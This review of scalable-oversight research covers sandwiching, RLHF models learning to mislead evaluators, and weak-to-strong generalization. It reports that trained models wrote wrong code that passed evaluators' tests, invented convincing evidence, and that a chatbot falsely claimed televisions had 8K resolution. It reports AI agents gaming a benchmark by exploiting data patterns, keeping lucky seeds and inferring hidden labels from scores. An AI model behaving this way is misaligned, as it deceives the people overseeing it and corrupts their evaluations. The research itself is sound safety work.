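On Diamond, a lay person who copied GPT-6 Astra's answers would score 96%, so even a perfect supervision method could add less than four percentage points.

Researchers can still use the questions if they choose them carefully. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives GPQA and two other difficult question sets to pairs of expert models, with less capable models as judges, and keeps only the questions on which the two experts disagree. At least one expert must be wrong, so the judge can't succeed by trusting both. But this filter also removes every question on which both experts make the same mistake, and a supervisor would have the least warning of those mistakes.

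### When training rewards the supervisor's mistakes

Bowman and colleagues' participants questioned a model that did not change during the experiment. RLHF changes the model, which could therefore learn to exploit what its supervisors miss. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows this most clearly.

In a pilot study, evaluators judged programs largely by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. Training therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after.

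The students tried at least as hard on the later programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely more on testing. In the question-answering experiments, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

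Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true score, which made them correct more often and far less likely to mislead evaluators when they were wrong. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

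The dispute over the question-answering results continued in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of Chandna and colleagues' critique that includes a reply from Wen's team. The team defends cutting the passages by saying that popular training software often does the same, and defends hiding the passage from the reward model by saying that real raters have no time to check a long article. The second defence is reasonable for an experiment about weak supervisors, who are supposed to know less than the model. The first is less convincing, because a model that can't see the passage doesn't know more than its supervisors.

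The programming result has held up better. In their ICLR Blogposts article, Chandna and colleagues found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But in the longer version, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The reward for passing two simple tests is a more obvious explanation. The result therefore shows only what happens when raters' approval depends on a few simple tests, and many real raters can judge programs better than such tests do.

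Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy that changes the timing of people's feedback. A chatbot helps a customer choose between three products, and it can see a table of features that the customer can't. The true score is −1 if the customer buys something that lacks what they need and 0 if they buy nothing. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if a customer pays $1,000 for a suitable television and the cheapest suitable one is $800, the score is 0.8.

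When the chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, the ratings rose but the true score fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it when neither did. In an alternative method, a language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the rater sees the simulation before scoring. With this method, ratings and true scores rose together. Another language model played the customer and rater in the main experiments, but the method also did better in a study with human participants.

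The simulation is kept separate from what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. But this remedy only works if customers can recognise a bad outcome when they see it. Anyone can find out that a television lacks a feature they wanted, while a lay person who receives a wrong answer about a chemical reaction may never see a consequence that reveals the error.

### Steering a model through small decisions

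The experiments so far ask people to judge finished answers. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), the non-expert instead guides the model before it does the main work. The task is to write a product requirements document, which tells developers what a website must do. A user might begin with only "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform".

The system divides the document into a tree of topics. For instance, user interface design might have a branch for how the site displays its content. At the end of each branch, the system asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system then summarises the user's preferences, revises the rest of the tree accordingly, and moves to the next branch. After the last branch, it writes the document.

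To score the result, the researchers needed to know what the user really wanted. For each of 37 test cases, they collected the features of a real website and had a language model write a requirements document from them. This hidden document represented the user's intent. They split it into separate requirements, and another language model judged which of these the finished document met. The alignment score is the share met, so a document that meets 13 of 20 requirements would score 0.65.

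| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary chat | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree did best with all three models. The paper's headline improvement of 54% is for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with ordinary chat, which did worse with that model than asking the user nothing. Against the coding tool, the improvement is 19%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is only about 4%. The headline figure also depends on how the document's five parts are weighted, and it drops to about 31% if they count equally.

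DeepSeek-R1, a language model, simulated nearly all of the users. It received the hidden document and instructions to answer as a non-expert would. On cases where human annotators agreed on the answer, it gave the same answer 68% of the time. One real non-expert worked through ten cases, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions.

An exchange with a human user shows how much the model can end up deciding. The project was a tool for monitoring how fast a website loads around the world. When asked how sensitive the alerts should be, what should count as slow, and which regions mattered most, the user accepted the system's recommendation on the first two questions and chose global coverage for the third. The user's supervision therefore added only consent on the first two. The final document included the web interface that the hidden document called for, but left out the two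 other ways it specified for technical staff to use the tool.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions. When GPT-5 wrote the documents, penalising the questioner each time the simulated user answered "don't care" raised the average score from 0.616 to 0.629. Adding rewards based on the hidden document raised it to 0.659. Only the first gain is evidence about non-expert supervision, because the hidden-document rewards bring the experts' knowledge into the training.

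This task's supervisor also differs from GPQA's. A person facing a chemistry question doesn't know the right answer, whereas the website's user already has the intent that the document should match and struggles only to put it into words. The study is good evidence that well-chosen questions can draw out more of what someone wants, but it provides much less evidence about whether that person would notice if the model recommended an insecure way of storing passwords.

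### How long can the experts stay ahead?

Sandwiching needs people who can grade the model, and their number is shrinking faster in some fields than in others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* estimates that, where models have overtaken experts, they have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or exceeding it in about one to two years. Recruiting participants, developing a method and repeating the test several times could easily take most of that time.

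Specialists are still well ahead on some work. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven AI systems attempted 32 unusual surgical cases, and expert graders passed 47 of the 224 attempts (21%). A surgeon in postgraduate training should be able to handle material at this level. But the models may have scored low because they lack the knowledge, in which case no supervisor could elicit it.

Epoch AI recommends that new reasoning benchmarks drop at least one of four traditional features: using only text, being short, being easy to grade, and being something human experts do better than AI. Sandwiching can drop any of the first three. The fourth is harder to drop because the experimenter still needs a trustworthy grade.

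The usual reply is that experimenters can weaken the supervisor instead of finding a stronger expert. QuALITY did this with a time limit. Its "experts" were ordinary readers with enough time, and their answers remain usable however good the models become. Debate researchers have used the same stories but hidden the text from the judge. A supervisor's lack of knowledge works similarly, since people outside a field can still struggle with GPQA's questions after models have mastered them.

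Withholding resources from people can make a comparison with AI unfair but still produce a useful supervision task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 difficult published medical cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists who could not use a search engine or consult colleagues, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI has overtaken the best available medical care. But a generalist without those aids would be a realistic weak supervisor, and the experimenter could grade the outcome against the known diagnoses.

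This reply answers part of the objection. The answer key still contains answers the supervisor doesn't know, but the model must also make enough mistakes for supervision to matter. An experimenter can arrange that by using an older model or by telling a strong one to argue for a wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues point out that debate has the same effect as the second method, because the side with the wrong answer has an incentive to mislead the judge.

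The bigger limitation is that a supervisor with five minutes to answer a question about a story lacks time rather than ability. They can ask for a quotation, find it in the text and understand it. People supervising work beyond human ability may have plenty of time and still be unable to follow the explanation. Lay people given graduate chemistry problems come closer to that position, though only on questions that specialists have already settled.

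## Can a weak model stand in for the human supervisor?

Recruiting non-experts as supervisors makes sandwiching experiments slow. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) replaced the non-experts with a small language model. The small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a much larger model stands in for a system beyond human ability. The small model labels a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the large model trains on those labels. The OpenAI researchers wanted to know whether the large model would copy the mistakes or outperform its supervisor.

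A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels might perform better than the weaker model, a result called weak-to-strong generalization. This might happen because the strong model has already been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, has probably learned much of what it needs to judge whether code follows an instruction, so training on the labels only has to bring out that ability. This approach doesn't improve the labels themselves, unlike methods that try to do so, such as having one model criticise another's answers.

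### Three training runs and one score

The researchers take a task with known answers, split its training data in half and train three models:

1. **The weak supervisor.** The small model trains on the correct answers to the first half. It then predicts the answers to the second half, and these predictions are the weak labels.
2. **The strong student.** The large model trains on the weak labels and never sees the correct answers.
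3. **The strong ceiling.** Another copy of the large model trains on correct answers. Its score is an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

All three then take the same test. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1, or 100%, means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one of Burns and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which sorted 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. A stronger student model scored 60.7% after training on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% after training on correct ones, so its PGR was 4.1/7.1, or about 58%. An even stronger student scored 64.2% after training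 on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 42%. The second student had a lower PGR, despite being more accurate than the first, because it fell further short of its score with correct labels.

PGR becomes unstable when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in which a small model supervised a larger one at judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The supervisor scored 67.71% and the ceiling was 69.42%, a gap of 1.71 points. Plain training on the weak labels gave 68.61%, for a PGR of 53%, and the best method gave 68.94%, for a PGR of 72%, so a difference of a third of a point in accuracy became 19 points of PGR. Another method scored 63.23%, a few points below the supervisor, and its PGR was −263%. A PGR is hard to interpret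 without the three scores it is calculated from, especially once someone optimises a method to raise it, as AI agents did in a 2026 experiment.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task. For the language tasks, they converted 22 standard datasets, on subjects such as science, ethics and common sense, into yes-or-no questions. The chess task was to find the best first move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, the model predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

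| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even for very wide gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but up to 40% or more when the gap was small | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preferences: roughly 10 to 20 points more |

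Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, even though training had only rewarded them for matching the weak labels. But results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to real alignment training, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to systems beyond human ability.

The chess results also show a weakness in PGR, which can be positive even when supervision makes the large model worse. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the large models could already solve some puzzles beforehand. Students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model with no extra training. As an invented example, suppose the supervisor solves 50% of puzzles, the large model without extra training 60%, the student 56% and the ceiling 70%. The PGR is 30%, although the student solves fewer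 puzzles than it did before training.

The confidence loss, which produced the largest gain, lets the student disagree with its supervisor. In plain training, the target for each question is the supervisor's label, which is a probability. The confidence loss mixes that label with the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's rounded answer

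For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives a 30% probability that an answer is correct while the student leans towards yes, plain training would pull the student towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student becomes more confident in its own answer. This helps only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. The method slightly hurt smaller students. It also rounded the student's answers so that half of each batch counted as yes, because the researchers had balanced the datasets that way. Rounding this way usually made little difference, but it relies on knowing the proportion of correct answers, which a supervisor of open-ended work would not know.

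When trained with this method by a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on the language tasks. No method worked in every setting. Training a series of increasingly large models, each labelling data for the next, helped in chess but gave only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. The researchers also checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, although they set aside the full GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

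### When the student copies its supervisor

With unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly would reproduce every error in them and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw students begin to do this. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, even within the first pass through the training data. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of questions.

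Stopping training at the best moment, rather than continuing to the end, would have raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 points on the language tasks. But finding that moment requires the correct answers, as did finding the peak of the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. This may be a result of the experiment's setup and may not hold for future systems. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, including their mistakes, but gives it little practice at predicting the mistakes of a small language model. A future system could be far better at imitating its human supervisors than these students were at imitating theirs, and the experiment would then make the problem look easier than it is.

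The researchers tested how much this matters by changing the kind of error while keeping the number of errors the same. When they flipped labels at random, students were much more accurate than the labels, because nothing in a question predicted whether its label was wrong. When they built the supervisor so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly, the student barely improved on it. In the most extreme version, they added a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict to every question. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. Nobody would supervise a model this way, but a model that can predict its supervisor's verdict almost perfectly is in much the same position as one that can read it. Burns and colleagues suggest comparing their results with those of real human supervisors, such as eight-year-olds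 supervising today's best models.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tried to limit copying by using weak labels only where the student seemed to need them. They trained the student to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. If its predicted chance of being correct was above 80%, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise, it trained on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 supervising a model of 14 billion parameters, the PGRs were as follows.

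| | Science questions (SciQ) | Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | Common-sense reading (CosmosQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weak label used | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| Confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| Weak labels used selectively | 65% | 15% | 35% |

The confidence loss made the student do worse than its supervisor on BoolQ, though it recovered 33% of the gap on the same questions with a better supervisor model. Its success in the 2023 experiments therefore doesn't carry over reliably to other models and tasks. The selective method did best on all three datasets with both supervisors.

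However, part of its gain came from training on a separate set of school science questions with correct answers, which the student needed in order to learn when it would be right. In a control using the better supervisor, the student did this training but still used every weak label. Its PGR on SciQ was 64%, compared with 45% for plain training and 71% for the full method, so most of the improvement there did not require choosing between labels. On CosmosQA, choosing mattered more (21%, 30% and 45%).

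The predictor also worked worst on hard material. Its score is how often it ranks a question the student gets right above one the student gets wrong, so guessing would score 50%. After training on school science, it scored 89% on SciQ but 48% on mathematical word problems. Without a reliable predictor of its own correctness, a student will sometimes replace a correct label with its own mistake.

### Reliable labels, but only for easy problems

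In the experiments so far, the supervisor labels every problem and is often wrong. Real supervisors may instead be reliable on easy problems and unable to label hard ones. In easy-to-hard generalization, the experimenter trains a model on correctly labeled easy problems and tests it on hard ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Their score, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), compares three versions of the same model on hard questions:

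SGR = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

SGR is measured from the untrained strong model's performance, so it is negative when training makes the model worse, a decline that PGR can miss. On science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, the SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. Often, the only easy data was eight or ten worked examples in the prompt. So few examples can hardly have taught a model college physics, and Hase and colleagues think the examples brought out knowledge the model already had.

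Easy labels can even be the better choice if they are also more accurate. In one comparison on high-school and college science questions, easy data gave better results than hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

The benefit shrank as the training examples got easier relative to the test questions. On college science questions, the SGR was 74% when the examples came from eighth-grade science and 57% when they came from third grade. Earlier chess results from Burns and colleagues were less encouraging. Training on puzzles that people find easy raised a model's average score, but on the hardest puzzles it did no better than the untrained model and sometimes slightly worse. Easy examples may be enough when a hard question mostly requires facts the model has already learned, and less useful when it requires deeper calculation.

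Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, instead used the easy problems to train a reward model. Like the early proposals for reward modelling, their approach assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one. They trained the reward model to score solutions to competition mathematics problems at levels 1 to 3 of five difficulty levels, both step by step and as a whole. For a harder problem, a second model generated many solutions, the reward model scored them, and the researchers selected the answer with the highest total score.

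With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a test covering all five levels. Models of that size had solved at most 46.4% by taking the most common of 256 answers, even when trained on every level. The reward model also helped when both approaches used the same number of solutions, particularly on levels 4 and 5. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning with the reward model reached 34.0%. It beat similar models trained on solutions to all five levels, which were supposed to be the ceiling. Sun and colleagues chose not to report a score like PGR because it would have exceeded 100%.

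Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to questions that people cannot reliably answer with any amount of effort, such as open scientific questions. They also could not rule out that the test questions were in their models' pretraining data.

### Has the student already seen the answers?

Burns and colleagues call a broader version of this problem pretraining leakage. Even if the student model has never seen the exact test question, its training data probably included correct human-written explanations of the same topic. Labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor then only have to bring out knowledge from that data. No such text will exist for abilities that no human has, so those abilities may be harder to bring out.

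The AlexNet experiment tested whether weak-to-strong generalization depends on leakage. The stronger vision models had learned from images alone, without labels, so they could not have picked up the categories from human answers. They still recovered 58% and 42% of the gap, so leakage is not necessary for weak-to-strong generalization. However, the experiment covered only one kind of task, with categories that people can easily see, so it provides little evidence about concepts that people don't have.

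Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, varied how much pretraining the student had received. The students were 154 copies of a Pythia model and 317 of an OLMo model, saved throughout pretraining. Both are open models with about 7 billion parameters. Supervisors with about 1 billion parameters labelled which of two chatbot answers was more helpful or less harmful.

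The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 Pythia copies, failed to outperform their supervisors. With further pretraining, performance rose above the supervisor's and then levelled off, though it fluctuated from copy to copy. The best predictor of success was how well a linear classifier could read the correct preference from the student's internal activity. The experiment trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen student, which helps explain this result. If such a layer can't learn the right distinction from correct labels, it is unlikely to learn it from faulty ones.

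Yao and colleagues also explain mathematically why the student's starting point matters. In their simplified model, the student searches for a true direction in a space with d dimensions. A random starting direction has a correlation with the true one of only about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000, which is too small to detect amid the noise in training. Pretraining gives the student a better start by finding the strongest pattern in the data, which they assume is related to the task. Training on weak labels then moves the student towards the true direction until its error stops falling. Their upper bound on the remaining error includes the term 2φ²/μ², where φ is an upper limit on the supervisor's bias and μ measures how strongly training pulls towards the true direction. Halving φ would cut this term to a quarter. In simulations, students that started with a correlation of 0.1 never beat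 the supervisor, while those that started at 0.7 or more soon did. With much longer training, the successful students drifted back towards the supervisor's level, as Burns and colleagues' results would suggest.

The study provides strong evidence that these students needed pretraining, but it can't show which part of pretraining they needed. Each later copy had been trained on more text, which gave it both better general concepts and more examples of people judging what is helpful or harmful. Only the examples are leakage. Separating the effects of the two would require a language model that had learned the concepts without being trained on the judgments.

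### When the supervisor meets unfamiliar data

In the original design, the supervisor labels the same kind of data it trained on, but people supervising a very capable system would often have to judge work unlike anything they had seen before. Jeon and colleagues tested this situation by training AlexNet on ordinary photographs and then having it label photographs with one of 19 kinds of distortion, such as blur, frost or visual noise. The student trained on those labels and was tested on photographs with the same distortion.

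On 11 of the 19 distortions, the student did worse than its supervisor, AlexNet. In ten of those, it did only slightly worse (PGR between 0 and −3%), and AlexNet had labelled fewer than a quarter of the images correctly. A supervisor that is wrong this often gives the student very little to learn from, so these cases are less informative than their number suggests.

More natural changes provide better evidence. On tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, the supervisor scored 66.9% and the student 67.8%, although the student's ceiling was 97.9%. On satellite images from a different period, the supervisor scored 26.2% and the student 25.7%, with a ceiling of 59.7%. On ordinary photographs, the same student had improved on the same supervisor's 54.9% by 12 points. The strong model could have done much better on the unfamiliar images, but training on the weak labels did not bring out that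 ability.

The damage was milder on text. With Amazon reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, PGR was 30% instead of 53% for one pair of models and 11% instead of 31% for another. With a supervisor trained on helpfulness but used to label harmlessness, PGR was 22%, almost the same as the 23% for a supervisor trained on harmlessness. However, the students with unfamiliar data had more training examples, three times as many in the harmlessness test, so these comparisons probably understate the damage.

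Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains only on examples where they all agree, then on all examples while learning how much weight to give each supervisor. Across three image datasets with natural changes, using three supervisors raised average accuracy from 46.8% to 51.5%, still far below the ceiling of 81.2%. The student usually learned to give the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without seeing any correct answers.

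They attribute this to the best supervisor's tendency to agree most closely with the group. If most of the supervisors shared a misunderstanding, the same procedure would favour those who held it. Most of the weak models in these experiments differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, so they are a poor guide to how often a group of human experts would all make the same mistake.

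## What happened when AI agents optimised the benchmark score?

Human researchers devised the weak-to-strong methods described so far. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents instead in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The performance gap recovered (PGR) suits automation because a computer can calculate it without human judgment. An agent can try an idea, check the score, change the idea and try again, which is called hill-climbing.

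### Nine agents and one score

The agents were nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated workspace for writing code and training models, and they shared their findings on a forum. Each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. In a comparison run without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

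The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The three tasks were predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred, checking solutions to maths problems and checking computer programs. Each task had ordinary test data and out-of-distribution test data, which differed from the training data in source or difficulty. The out-of-distribution maths data used questions from AIME, a school competition, and the out-of-distribution coding data used harder problems.

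The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. To test an idea, an agent could send its predictions to a separate scoring service as often as it liked, and the service returned a PGR. The agents hill-climbed only on the chat task, because on the other two they kept finding ways to score well without using the weak supervisor.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97, so the student did almost as well as it would have with correct labels. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

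The two figures are not directly comparable. The researchers adapted published methods, while the agents could invent their own and had far more working hours. The agents also repeatedly checked their attempts against the test data, so 0.97 is the best result of a long search, and the data was no longer an independent test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it had in effect become a validation set, which is data developers use to choose between versions of a method.

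### How one of the methods worked

One of the agents' methods reached a PGR of 0.78 by estimating how far to trust each weak label:

1. Before any training, ask the strong model which of the two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
2. Estimate how reliable each weak label is. The clues are the supervisor's confidence, the strength and consistency of the strong model's preference, and whether the two models agree.
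3. Combine the label with the strong model's preference to get a probability that each reply is better.
4. Train the strong model on these probabilities, then use the trained model to re-estimate the labels' reliability. Do this twice.

As an invented example, suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better than reply B, but the weak supervisor's label favours B. If the supervisor picks the better reply 60% of the time on comparisons like this one, the combined probability for A is (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 61%, and the student trains mostly towards A. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability for A falls to about 21%, and the student trains mostly towards B.

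Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, rewarded the student for confident preferences that stayed the same when the order of the two replies was swapped. Both methods rely heavily on what the strong model can already do. They are useful if the aim is to get good work out of a strong model by any means, but their scores are weaker evidence of how well a student generalises from weak labels alone.

### Raising the score without solving the problem

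The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with supervision. None of the researchers had predicted them.

Some agents exploited patterns in the data. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor and had the strong model choose that answer. The programs in the coding task came from several language models, and an agent worked out how to group them by the model that had probably written them, which helped because some groups contained more correct programs than others. Agents also ran programs against tests they had written. This is a sensible way to check a program, but it bypasses both models, so it doesn't test whether one can supervise the other.

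Other agents exploited the scoring. They trained the same method many times with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result, in one extreme case using it to train the next generation of models. Agents also worked out the correct labels for a few test examples from how the score changed with their submissions, although the service never revealed a label. Limiting submissions stopped this behaviour only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten across hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and continued.

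Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. But the out-of-distribution tests, which should have been a safeguard, missed some of the shortcuts, probably because the new data differed in ways that did not affect those shortcuts. For example, recognising which language model wrote a solution still helps on harder programming problems if the same models wrote the solutions. Out-of-distribution data catches a shortcut only if it breaks the pattern the shortcut relies on, and the researchers didn't know about these patterns in advance.

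### Did the methods work elsewhere?

A stronger test is to apply a method to a task that played no part in its development. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to maths and coding, changing only their settings. The first had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding result was about double the best human-tuned one. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. This method depended on the strong model's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code.

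The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which replies people found helpful. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it was the label-trusting method explained above, which did not score highest.

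The researchers think this happened because Sonnet 4's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked the model only for an immediate choice of A or B, and they suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. The trial shows that a PGR of 0.78 on two small models was a poor guide to the result on a large one, but one trial of one method can't show that the agents' ideas fail at production scale.

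### Ten failures and several kinds of test

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a second study, used more safeguards. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters) to stop misbehaving in ten specific ways. Five agents worked on each type of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

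For each failure, the agents repeatedly adjusted their methods to raise scores on three to five benchmarks. A held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested the same kind of failure with different material. Three capability benchmarks tested knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and a clear drop on any of them disqualified the method.

A method's score on each hill-climbing benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. Shares of 90%, 40% and 10% average 47%, but their geometric mean is 33%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero overall.

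The paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, labels the best result for each failure:

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Asserts under pressure what it denies when asked neutrally | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it processes | 79% |
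| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
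| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

The top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. For the remaining tests, the researchers chose whichever of the leading methods for each failure had the best held-out result. The chosen methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The most independent test was Petri, an auditing tool in which an auditor model invents scenarios to provoke the failure and a judge model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. The agents had not optimised their methods against Petri, and the researchers had not used it to choose between those methods. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. This is good evidence of a real change in behaviour, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge and could have missed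 the same things in both roles.

The revised version makes more modest claims than the first. It drops "reliably" from the title and describes general capability as "largely" preserved. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed because the benchmark was too small for a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear.

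### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had published on the failure they worked on and had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

However, the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The scoring made this a serious handicap, because an idea that fixed two benchmarks and left a third unchanged would score zero. An agent could see which benchmark was keeping its score down and try again. In three of the seven cases, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

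Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* highlights that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the first figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all six human proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' lead at 20% when comparing the best methods from each side.

The agents' advantage seems to come more from repeated testing than from original ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea showed no clear difference from 30 that didn't. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

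In another experiment, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. This was a better result at production scale than the April trial, but the agents had optimised their Petri scores directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test in this experiment. The two models were also very close in capability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on Epoch AI's capability index and the early Opus 4.8 scoring 158.

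### Are evaluations now the bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. Costs support the claim that having and testing ideas is becoming less of an obstacle. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher. The opposing view is that repeatedly optimising a benchmark score makes it less informative, because after hundreds of attempts a high score may show only that the agents have learned how to raise it.

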